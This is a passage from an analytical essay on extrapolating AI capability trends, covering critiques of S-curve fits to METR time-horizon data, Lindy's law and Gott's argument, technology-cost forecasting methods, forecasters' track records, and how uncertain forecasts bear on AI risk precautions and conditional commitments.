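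Ge and colleagues say they want to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast themselves. They call continued exponential growth plausible. They also acknowledge that they tested their curves on the same data they used to fit them, that their models have more adjustable parameters than METR's, and that the errors can't be compared fairly because the fitting methods had different goals. *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, the version for the machine-learning conference ICML, adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

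### Minutes or log minutes

Ge and colleagues fitted a single S-curve by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself, while METR fitted an exponential by minimising squared errors in the horizon's logarithm. On a logarithmic scale, a 10% error counts the same for every model. In minutes, a 10% error is 0.4 minutes for GPT-4, which has a horizon of 4 minutes, and 13.7 minutes for GPT-5, which has a horizon of 137 minutes. After squaring, GPT-5's error counts almost 1,200 times as much as GPT-4's.

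A curve that gave GPT-4 a horizon of 8 minutes, twice the correct figure, would add only about 1 to the mean squared error. The S-curve's score of 27 therefore shows that it closely follows a handful of models from late 2024 and 2025, and earlier models have almost no influence on the score. Ge and colleagues also put METR's exponential at a disadvantage by scoring it on errors in minutes, which METR had not tried to minimise.

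The logarithmic scale suits these data better because uncertainty in a time horizon is roughly proportional to the horizon. A forecaster might still want to give recent models more weight, because the causes of progress change, but that can also be done on a logarithmic scale. METR's trend for models since 2024 in effect does this, and the result is an exponential with faster growth.

METR's exponential probably scored badly partly because growth had sped up. Doubling every seven months would have taken GPT-4's 4 minutes in March 2023 to about 70 minutes by August 2025, around half of GPT-5's result. An S-curve can follow such a rise more closely because it can be steeper than the long-run exponential before it bends. So a large part of the gap between 27 and 340 could come from recent models beating the old trend, which is not evidence of a plateau.

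Growth did slow briefly around the fitted inflection point. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. From April to August 2025, the doubling time was about six and a half months. Anyone fitting a curve mainly to these models could easily mistake a few slow months for a permanent slowdown. The next big increase came in late November, less than four months after GPT-5, when Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 5 hours, more than double GPT-5's horizon.

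The choice of scale can even turn an S-curve into an exponential. Suppose again that a model fails a task if it gets any step wrong. At 99% accuracy per step, it has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.5%, that length rises to 138 steps, and at 99.75% to 277. Accuracy per step is levelling off towards 100%, but each halving of the error rate doubles the length of task the model can complete. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a 2025 paper by Sinha and others that Ge and colleagues cite, makes this point about long tasks.

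The time horizon would then level off only if something stopped the error rate from falling. If even the best possible model got one step in a thousand wrong, the 50% horizon could not exceed about 700 steps, though checking and correcting earlier steps could raise that limit. Critics could therefore argue for a ceiling more directly by looking for kinds of error that don't become rarer as models improve, instead of fitting curves to release dates.

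### How the predicted ceiling fared

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. The fitted inflection date, 6 June 2025, is between the releases of o3 and Grok 4, whose horizons were 92 and 110 minutes, so the curve's value on that date must have been about 103 minutes. This implies a ceiling of about 3.4 hours.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Multiple of the implied ceiling |
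|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours (5.3 to 66) | 3.5 (1.6 to 19) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week | 12 |

The table counts a work week as 40 hours. The paper's 15 models do not include Opus 4.5, although the estimate for that model is dated 19 December 2025 in METR's update log, almost seven weeks before the paper appeared. Including it would have raised the fitted ceiling.

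Measurement error can't explain why the prediction failed. Even the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than one and a half times the implied ceiling. If METR had overestimated every human completion time by the same factor, correcting the error would shrink the ceiling and the later horizons equally, so their ratio would stay the same. A different S-curve would not have predicted much better. The Gompertz curve, which statisticians often use for growth that slows early, has its inflection point at about 37% of its ceiling. With the same inflection point, its ceiling would be about 4.7 hours, still below Opus 4.5's horizon.

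The two-part model allowed more growth, but its ceiling was probably too low as well. Its projection stayed close to METR's seven-month trend until about July 2026. Extending that trend from GPT-5 gives a horizon of about 6 hours in June 2026. At that point the reasoning part would be at half its ceiling and the base part at more than half, so each could at most double the total horizon, which puts the ceiling at about 25 hours or less. Astra's work-week horizon exceeds this, though METR's measurements are least certain for tasks this long. OpenAI's pretraining loss also began to fall steeply in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with base models having levelled off after 2024.

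Astral Codex Ten lists failed predictions that an exponential would flatten, with the Wharton S-curve first and solar power forecasts second. Solar forecasters repeatedly predicted that annual installations would level off, but installations kept growing. These examples show that forecasters can call an S-curve years too early. They don't show how often this happens, because the list includes only failures. People have also made the opposite mistake, extrapolating many exponentials too far.

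### When several S-curves add up to an exponential

The failure of one fitted ceiling does not refute a more general argument by Ge and colleagues, that an exponential can consist of successive S-curves. Suppose each new technology multiplies capability by ten over two years and then stops helping. As long as the next one arrives just in time, capability grows about tenfold every two years. If a successor fails to arrive, growth ends within two years, but the data up to that point are the same in both cases.

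The history of AI fits this description reasonably well. Larger pretraining runs drove most of the early progress, and RL and long reasoning took over when pretraining stalled at OpenAI. Continued growth may therefore depend on further breakthroughs, as Ge and colleagues argue. They leave it to experts to judge whether any are coming.

Their theorem fits the recent record less well. If a fixed set of similar technologies had been driving progress from the start, the doubling time should have lengthened as each one flattened. Instead it fell from about seven months to about four. That requires a technology that arrived later or improved faster than the earlier ones, as reasoning did. Unlike the theorem's identical S-curves, the two-part model can represent this, because its reasoning component has its own growth rate and is absent from earlier AI models.

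The argument is also hard to test until someone says what counts as a breakthrough. If horizons keep doubling through 2027, its supporters can credit a new technology, such as better pretraining, a new kind of RL or AI systems doing research, and if horizons stop growing, they can say no breakthrough came. To make the argument testable, they would need to name the current technologies, estimate how much further each can take capability, and state in advance what would count as a new one.

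In Astral Codex Ten's account, the airspeed record rose through three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets, and each improved until it reached its limits. The last generation, ramjets, reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. An engineer who understood ramjets and an economist who understood the demand for faster aircraft might have predicted that the record would stop rising there, but a chart of past records could not have revealed it. Nobody understands AI training that well, so forecasters often fall back on general rules about how long trends last, which the section "How long should an unexplained trend be expected to last?" examines.

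## How long should an unexplained trend be expected to last?

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten that people who can't explain a trend should by default expect it to continue for about as long as it already has. This rule is known as Lindy's law. Alexander dates the scaling era in AI from 2019, which made the trend seven years old, so he expects it to last roughly another seven. He puts the chance that it will end within two years at 22%.

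Alexander illustrates the rule with a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and walks past two of them. One last erupted 100,000 years ago and is very unlikely to erupt in the next hour, because that would mean the visitor had arrived in the last tiny fraction of a very long wait. The other erupted ten minutes ago, so its eruptions are probably minutes or hours apart, and it will likely erupt again within the hour.

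### Where the 22% comes from

If a trend has already lasted t years, the formula behind Alexander's figure is:

P(it lasts at least s more years) = t / (t + s)

For t = 7 and s = 2 this is 7/9, or 78%, which leaves a 22% chance that the trend ends sooner.

One way to derive the formula is to suppose that the trend has a constant risk λ of ending each year, but nobody knows how large λ is. At the start, every value of λ is equally plausible. A trend with risk λ survives t years with probability e^(−λt), so the longer it survives, the less plausible the high values become. After t years the probability density of λ is t × e^(−λt). Averaging the chance of surviving another s years over this density gives:

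∫ t × e^(−λt) × e^(−λs) dλ = t / (t + s), with λ running from 0 to infinity

The risk in this derivation never falls. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that a constant or even rising risk can produce Lindy's law if its size is unknown, although people often assume that the law applies only to things that become more robust with age. Suppose half of all new trends have a 50% chance of ending each year and the other half have a 5% chance. A new trend then has a 27.5% chance of ending in its first year. After seven years nearly all the fragile trends have ended, so a trend that is still going has only a 5.5% chance of ending in the next year, even though each trend's own risk has stayed the same.

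The further seven years are the median under this formula, although Alexander describes them as an average. The mean is infinite, because the formula leaves a small chance of extremely long survival. For the mean to be seven years, the formula would have to be squared, which would make the trend much more likely to end soon.

| | t / (t + s) | Square of t / (t + s) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ending within 1 year | 12.5% | 23% |
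| Within 2 years | 22% | 40% |
| Within 7 years | 50% | 75% |
| Within 21 years | 75% | 94% |
| Median further life | 7 years | 2.9 years |
| Mean further life | Infinite | 7 years |

Both columns are versions of Lindy's law, and someone who knows nothing about a trend has no way to choose between them. Alexander says he doesn't know what assuming this kind of distribution means in the case of AI.

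### Gott's argument and its critics

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived the same formula differently in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (*Nature*, 1993). He had the idea in 1969 while visiting the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. If nothing was special about the timing of his visit, there was a 50% chance that he was there during the middle half of the Wall's life. In that case, the Wall would last between a third and three times as long again as it already had, or between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later, within that range.

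At 95% confidence, a trend's remaining life is between 1/39 of its current age and 39 times that age. A seven-year-old AI trend would therefore last between nine more weeks and 273 more years.

Gott has tested the rule on large groups, including all 313 heads of state and government who were in power on the day his *Nature* paper appeared. By July 2003, the 95% range had been right for 295 of them and wrong for 17, with one case undecided (Gott 2007, *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*).

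The physicist Carlton Caves thinks the argument is mistaken. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), he imagines meeting a woman at her 50th birthday party. Gott's formula gives her a one in three chance of living past 150. Caves argues that someone who learns a thing's age should keep their earlier beliefs about how long such things last, and just rule out lifespans shorter than that age. This produces Gott's formula only if the earlier beliefs involve no typical timescale, with the probability of a lifespan T proportional to 1/T². People know roughly how long humans live, so the formula fails for the woman.

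Caves also thinks the rule's successes prove little, since few things would fall outside a range that runs from 1/39 to 39 times their present age. In a follow-up, *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), he calls the true part of Gott's rule trivial. Bathing machines, the subject of a blog post called *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect*, show why. They were wheeled huts in which swimmers changed their clothes, and people used them from about 1735 to the early 1920s. Someone who applied Gott's 50% range every year would have been right half the time, from about 1781 to 1874. That success rate is guaranteed for anything that ends, even a fashion that lasts six months, so it can't show whether 2026 is near the beginning or the end of AI's growth.

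Gott accepts that some moments are special, and he wouldn't use the rule at a wedding, because the guests are there to see the marriage begin. People who write about AI trends may have a similar problem, since they tend to write when progress has just become unusually fast.

### When did the trend begin?

Even someone who accepts Lindy's law has to decide what the trend is and when it started. The table applies the basic formula to ages as of 2026.

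| Trend | Age | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute since 2010 | 16 years | 11% |
| The scaling era since 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Faster growth in capability since 2024 | 2 years | 50% |
| Steeper fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since February | 10 months | 71% |

Alexander's wording supports the third row better than the second. He says the median time until a mysterious trend changes shape should equal the time since its last change. The growth of time horizons last changed in 2024, so by his rule the chance of another change within two years is 50%.

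Growth could also speed up again or return to its pre-2024 pace instead of levelling off. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours, they would reach a working month of 170 hours in about seven and a half months. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, this would take just under 15 months. The end of the recent trend could therefore delay a dangerous level of capability by less than a year, though someone told only that "the trend has a 50% chance of ending" might expect a much longer delay.

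A common complaint about Alexander's argument is that trends don't have definite lifetimes. A play closes on a particular night, but a growth rate can drift for years, and two people who agree on every data point can disagree about whether the trend has ended. The rule is also only as good as the group of cases it is drawn from. Benchmarks usually saturate within one to three years, while Moore's law lasted 43, so a seven-year-old trend is very old compared with benchmarks but young compared with Moore's law.

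These are good reasons to distrust the exact 22% figure, but Alexander mainly wants to shift the burden of proof. He argues that anyone who is sure AI progress will stop before some frightening level should either present a model of what will stop it or explain why they reject Lindy's law. This demand is reasonable, and it applies equally to people who expect rapid growth to last a long time. Under the same formula, a seven-year-old trend has only a one in three chance of lasting another 14 years.

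### Forecasting without an end date

A statistical method from economics avoids the question of when a trend ends. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift. Let y be the natural logarithm of the cost. Then:

y next year = y this year + μ + noise

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall, and the noise has standard deviation K. The effect of an unusually bad year persists, because each year starts from where the last one ended.

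To forecast τ years ahead, they estimate μ from the last m yearly changes and add τ × μ to the current y. The expected squared error, measured in units of K², is:

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the bracket comes from random shocks, which accumulate every year. The τ²/m comes from error in estimating the slope μ, and it grows faster because a small error in the slope matters more further ahead. The first factor accounts for the need to estimate K as well. The two terms in the bracket are equal when τ equals m, so a forecaster who looks as far ahead as the record goes back, as someone applying Lindy's law might, faces as much uncertainty from the slope as from all the future shocks.

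In practice, good and bad years tend to come in runs, which makes forecasts worse. Farmer and Lafond handle this with a further constant, θ, which they set to 0.63 to match the errors they observed. With a long enough record, the variance of the forecast is then:

K² × [(1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²)

Their example is the price of solar panels, which was $0.82 per watt in 2013. They had 33 yearly changes, with μ = −0.10 and K = 0.15. For 2030, τ is 17 and the calculation goes as follows:

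1. The expected change in y is 17 × −0.10 = −1.7, which gives a median price of $0.15.
2. τ + τ²/m is 17 + 289/33, or 25.8.
3. The whole formula gives a variance of 1.07, so the standard deviation is 1.03.
4. The price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013 only if y came out 1.7 above its expected value. That is 1.65 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 5%.

The range widens quickly with distance:

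| Years ahead | Median price per watt | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.00 |
| 5 | $0.50 | $0.20 to $1.25 |
| 10 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.26 |
| 17 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.13 |

The top of the range is about 1.8 times the bottom at one year and nearly 60 times the bottom at 17 years. Even so, a continued fall in price is much more likely than any particular price.

Farmer and Lafond tested the method by making over 6,000 forecasts from various past dates for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each using only the preceding six years of data. The errors grew the further ahead the forecast was, much as the formula predicts, and they include the effect of trends that broke. Beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be slower than forecast, although there was less data at that range.

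The test is somewhat biased in favor of trends continuing. The researchers began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record, including nuclear power. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones to drop.

They also found that faster-improving technologies are less predictable, with K roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times μ, the speed of improvement. We can apply this crudely to AI. Time horizons that double every seven months have a μ of 1.19, faster than anything in the sample, which would put K at about 0.92. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the data covered six years. For a forecast from then to 17 months ahead, the simpler formula gives a typical error of a factor of 4.8.

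If the time horizon had kept doubling every seven months from o3's 92 minutes, it would have reached about 8 hours in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours, 4.8 times as long. An error of that size is about what we would expect from experience with other technologies. If the old trend had been too high by the same factor, the horizon would have been 1.7 hours, barely longer than o3's.

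### Trends and mechanisms

Alexander recommends Lindy's law only for people who don't understand the process behind a trend. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, puts even more weight on understanding that process. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) accepts that extrapolation is often the better guide to tasks that AI can already do at least poorly. But extrapolation doesn't work for tasks that AI can't do at all, because scores that have always been zero show no trend to extend.

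Erdil gives examples of forecasters who assumed that future AI would be a better version of current AI. The table of what AI could do in a 2016 article by the AI researcher Andrew Ng didn't mention programming, mathematics, answering questions or generating images. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. He started from the share of tasks that existing language models and vision systems could affect, then multiplied by the share worth automating and the likely savings. Erdil thinks this estimate is reasonable for improved language models, but not for systems that will learn to do new kinds of work.

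His alternative starts from the human brain:

1. The brain does roughly 10^15 operations a second and learns with about 10^24 in total. Developers can already afford both, so what they lack is an algorithm as good as the brain's.
2. Evolution found that algorithm with at most 10^45 operations' worth of search.
3. Developers have used perhaps 10^30 operations so far, and Erdil expects the total to grow about a thousandfold by 2030.
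4. If the amount of search required is equally likely to fall anywhere in the 15 orders of magnitude between 10^30 and 10^45, the next three orders have a 3/15, or 20%, chance of being enough.

Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

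The first step draws on knowledge about brains and computers, but the last is another assumption of ignorance, much like the one behind Lindy's law. Reasoning from mechanisms therefore still involves guesswork, though in a different place. If the upper limit were 10^40 instead of 10^45, the 20% would become 30%.

Reasoning about mechanisms can also lead people to expect a trend to stop too soon, because the obstacles ahead are easier to list than inventions nobody has made yet. Alexander notes that AI researchers keep finding new ways to generate training data when they seem about to run out, though he doesn't know how long they can continue.

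But trends sometimes stop for reasons an expert could have seen, as the airspeed record did. By 1976 it had been rising for about 70 years, so Lindy's law would have implied a 97% chance that it would keep rising for at least two more years. Nobody has broken the 1976 record. The price of nails fell by about 90% between the late 18th century and the middle of the 20th, then stopped falling.

Gott's work includes an example of combining the two approaches. When his *Nature* paper appeared, Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days. From that fact alone, Gott's 95% range for the rest of Clinton's time in office was 3 to 4,953 days. The records of earlier presidents narrowed it to 72 to 4,295 days. Adding the election calendar and the two-term limit narrowed it to 226 to 2,796 days, and Clinton left office 2,795 days after the paper appeared. Gott says such evidence is better than his rule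 where it exists. For AI, what people know about chips, power and data can narrow the range in a similar way, although it is much less definite than election dates and term limits.

### Who has been right so far?

The best-known forecasting errors about AI in 2025 and 2026 were underestimates of progress. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Extrapolating the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours, and she raised her estimate because growth might have sped up. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and by March she expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

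Her correction may have been slightly too large. GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours in September matched the top of her original range. Doubling every 3.6 months from there would give just under 80 hours at the end of December.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
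|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours at the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
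| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment | Not large (most forecasters) | Not large |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that people would have done well to assume that whatever these leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months.

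Todd explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster growth that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the new trend and the old one. That was sensible at the time, because under Lindy's law a one-year-old trend has only a 40% chance of lasting another 18 months. He turned out to be wrong, but many careful forecasters would also have been wrong if they had followed Alexander's rule and counted the trend's age from the latest change.

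Some forecasters came close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey in which people predicted benchmark scores for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also close on most of the other tests. Their largest miss was on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, where they expected 62% and the best model scored 82%.

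Other collections give the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. Of the five it had settled by September, only one had come true. The failures included claims that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that radiologists would be obsolete. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) goes back to 1958, when Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted a computer chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. The archive also lists I. J. Good's prediction that someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

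These records differ mainly because of how people chose the cases. Bold predictions attract attention, and they are usually too early, so a list of famous forecasts will make AI look overhyped. Alexander's list of failed plateau predictions has the opposite bias. Besides solar power, it includes the United Nations' birth-rate forecasts, which repeatedly predicted that falling rates would level off. Even that trend can eventually change, and Alexander says it may have done so in South Korea last year.

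A fairer test fixes the questions before anyone knows the answers, as Epoch AI's survey did and as the forecasting panel that Todd joined in August 2025 does. But many questions about the same period aren't independent tests. Benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue all rose quickly in 2025 and 2026 for related reasons, so a forecaster who guessed right about the pace of AI progress would have done well on nearly all of them. Todd's results are strong evidence that people underestimated AI progress over those 18 months, but much weaker evidence that they are underestimating it for the next 18.

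## How much concern does an uncertain extrapolation justify?

People can reasonably prepare for continued AI progress without being confident that it will happen, just as they insure houses that will probably never burn down. How much preparation makes sense depends on the chance of a disaster, how bad it would be and what the preparation costs.

### The risk as a product

The expected harm over a given period is a product of three factors, where T is the dangerous level of capability:

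expected harm = P(capability passes T) × P(disaster, if it does) × size of the disaster

The saturation objection concerns only the first factor. "Early saturation" here means that capability levels off below T. Using invented numbers, suppose that without early saturation, capability has a 90% chance of passing T within ten years, and that passing T brings a 10% chance of a disaster that kills a million people.

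| Chance of early saturation | Chance of passing T | Chance of disaster | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 72% | 7.2% | 72,000 |
| 50% | 45% | 4.5% | 45,000 |
| 80% | 18% | 1.8% | 18,000 |
| 95% | 4.5% | 0.45% | 4,500 |
| 99% | 0.9% | 0.09% | 900 |

Raising the chance of early saturation from 20% to 80% cuts the risk by three-quarters, but the remaining 1.8% chance of a million deaths is still worth a lot of effort to avoid. To cut the original risk a hundredfold, someone would have to be 99.2% sure of early saturation.

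The result depends just as much on the 10% chance of disaster. If that chance were 0.1%, the risk in the top row would fall to 0.072%, below the risk in the bottom row. So someone who expects rapid progress but trusts society's defences may have less reason to worry than someone who is almost sure that progress will stop.

Growth curves provide no evidence about this second factor, and past harm provides little. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that the trend in deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction, but that trend reflects current AI, not the future systems people fear. Better evidence would come from testing whether models pursue goals their developers didn't intend and whether defences withstand attacks that use AI.

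The factors also depend on each other. A lower capability threshold T is easier to reach, but the disaster it makes possible is usually smaller or less certain. For harms that don't require superhuman ability, such as large-scale fraud, the probability of reaching T may already be close to 1, so a plateau in capability would do little to prevent them.

Multiplying uncertain factors can also give a misleading impression of precision. Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* gives a best estimate of about 1.6% for the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. Bates stresses that averages mislead when the inputs could be wrong by orders of magnitude, and thinks the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. Suppose the chance of disaster is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. The average is 10%, although neither possibility is close to it. Anyone who must act before learning which is true should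 use 10%, but should also be willing to pay for research that could reveal the answer.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

An expert who calculates a probability is really giving the probability on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write this as a formula, where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound:

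P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, the overall chance is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

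Their main example is particle accelerators, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. One safety analysis put the risk from strange matter at less than two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety case after the accelerator had run for five years, although their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower.

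Arguments about AI are much less reliable than arguments in particle physics, so the correction matters at much less extreme probabilities. Suppose an argument for saturation puts the chance of passing T within ten years at 1%. If there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 50% chance of passing T if it is, the overall chance is:

0.01 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 10.8%

The same correction applies to arguments for danger. An estimate of 95% falls to 86%, which nearly triples the chance of staying below T, from 5% to 14%. An estimate of 40% barely changes, rising to 42%. Doubt about arguments moves confident forecasts on either side towards the middle. It doesn't move them to zero, because capability can pass T even if a particular argument that it will do so is wrong.

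Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in calculation from errors in the model and in the underlying theory. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's temperature and the way heat moves through rock that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but it is about 4.5 billion years old. His estimate left out heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had discovered yet. A forecast that AI will run out of data or computing power could fail similarly if someone invents a training method that needs less of them. A forecast of explosive growth could fail because some step in research can't be sped up.

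Independent arguments make a conclusion more secure. If two arguments each have an independent 20% chance of being flawed, both will be flawed only 4% of the time, and the chance of passing T in the example falls from 10.8% to about 3%. But arguments for an AI plateau often share a weakness. For example, a much more efficient learning algorithm would undermine both a forecast based on scarce data and one based on scarce chips.

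### Tiny probabilities and false alarms

Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't prohibit everything, even if no argument for safety is certain. Nobody knows of any way that dropping a pencil could destroy the world, they reply, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. People have described specific ways advanced AI could cause harm, so the possibilities don't cancel out as neatly for AI.

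A related worry is called Pascal's mugging. A stranger threatens an enormous harm unless you hand over your wallet. If you multiply probabilities by consequences, a large enough threat outweighs any doubt about whether the stranger can carry it out. By the same reasoning, someone could justify almost any restriction on AI by claiming a tiny chance of a vast enough disaster.

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, accepts this objection as reasonable in general but argues that it is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities in dispute are far from tiny. Even Bates's 1.6%, which Bates calls a radical claim because it is so low, is higher than the one in 100 chance of disaster that some NASA engineers gave for a Space Shuttle launch. An argument based on figures like these doesn't need infinite stakes or trillions of future people, since even a 1% chance of losing a million lives is a serious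 risk by ordinary standards.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe mean anything. They argue that insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither similar past events nor a precise model. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. A product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating probabilities lets people check who forecasts well.

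That reply is stronger for forecasts of capability than for forecasts of catastrophe. People can score forecasts of benchmark results within a year or two, but a good record on those doesn't establish that someone can judge the chance of extinction. Still, people who refuse to use probabilities have to choose too, and anyone who says that restrictions would do more harm than good is also judging how likely various outcomes are.

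False alarms do harm too. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on how institutions weigh false alarms against missed cases. Emergency rooms treat many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is so dangerous. Courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. Price concludes that the case for setting aside a possible AI catastrophe must meet an exceedingly high standard.

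This is a good argument for investigating the risk, but it doesn't justify every measure against it. Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $2 trillion. It is worth buying if the chance of disaster is above 1%, as it is in the first three rows of the earlier table. An equally effective precaution that costs $200 billion is worth buying only if the chance is above 20%, which it isn't in any row. The calculation also has to include any chance that a precaution could make the disaster more likely.

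### The normal-technology objection

Narayanan and Kapoor think many drastic precautions are of this last kind. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. It predicts that AI's economic and social effects will take decades, because new methods have to become products and organisations then have to change how they work to use them. Electric generators brought few productivity gains for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines first. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, since nobody could safely let them learn from millions of crashes.

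This objection applies even if capability keeps growing, because people may still have years to notice problems and respond before they rely on AI for anything critical. That time would reduce the second factor in the risk product. The objection is a good reason to doubt that a jump in benchmark scores will quickly transform hospitals or courts.

The argument from slow adoption is much weaker for misuse. In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan agree that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their case on misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. They note that automated tools have been better than people at finding software flaws for years, and that defenders used the same tools to fix them. But they also recall a period when teenagers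 could bring down major websites, and say that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk from AI. Slow adoption also offers little protection from what happens inside AI companies, which already use their newest models to do research.

Instead of drastic measures, Narayanan and Kapoor propose building resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. Ways to do this include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and AI-assisted security testing for hospitals. Many of these would be useful even if AI progress stopped, so the case for them hardly depends on extrapolation.

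They oppose "nonproliferation", meaning policies that keep powerful AI in the hands of a few companies or governments, because they think it would concentrate power and leave defenders unprepared once the technology spread. They also mention the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software because it feared criminals would use it. Courts and officials eventually rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

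Rapid algorithmic progress supports part of this case. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost less than $5 million in three years, even without cheaper chips. Controls on who can train a model of a given ability would therefore become harder to enforce over time.

Resilience also has a gap, because society can't recover from a permanent loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that risk speculative, but they accept that it may be too late to act once there is concrete evidence of an existential risk. They also acknowledge that releasing models openly, which they favour because it lets defenders use them, would make a superintelligent AI harder to contain. They recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course, which requires a way to tell when to do so.

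### Forecasts and triggers

One way to act on an uncertain extrapolation is to make a conditional commitment, a promise to take a certain action if a measurement reaches a certain threshold. People can agree to this even if they disagree about whether AI capabilities will level off. Someone who is sure that they will level off below the threshold gives up little by agreeing, because they expect never to have to act on the promise.

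The longer the safeguard takes to put in place, the further ahead we have to extrapolate. If capability doubles every d months and the safeguard takes m months, work must begin by the time capability reaches T × 2^(−m/d) for the safeguard to be ready at T. The table uses the doubling times of the recent and older time-horizon trends.

| Time needed for the safeguard | Trigger if capability doubles every 4 months | Trigger if it doubles every 7 months |
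|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 71% of T | 82% of T |
| 1 year | 12.5% of T | 30% of T |
| 3 years | 0.2% of T | 2.8% of T |

A company that can restrict access to a model within two months can wait until measured capability is fairly close to T. A government that needs three years to secure its power grid has to start when capability is a small fraction of T, so its decision rests mostly on a forecast. The capability level at which it has to start also differs 14-fold between the two growth rates. Measurement error is a reason to start earlier in every case.

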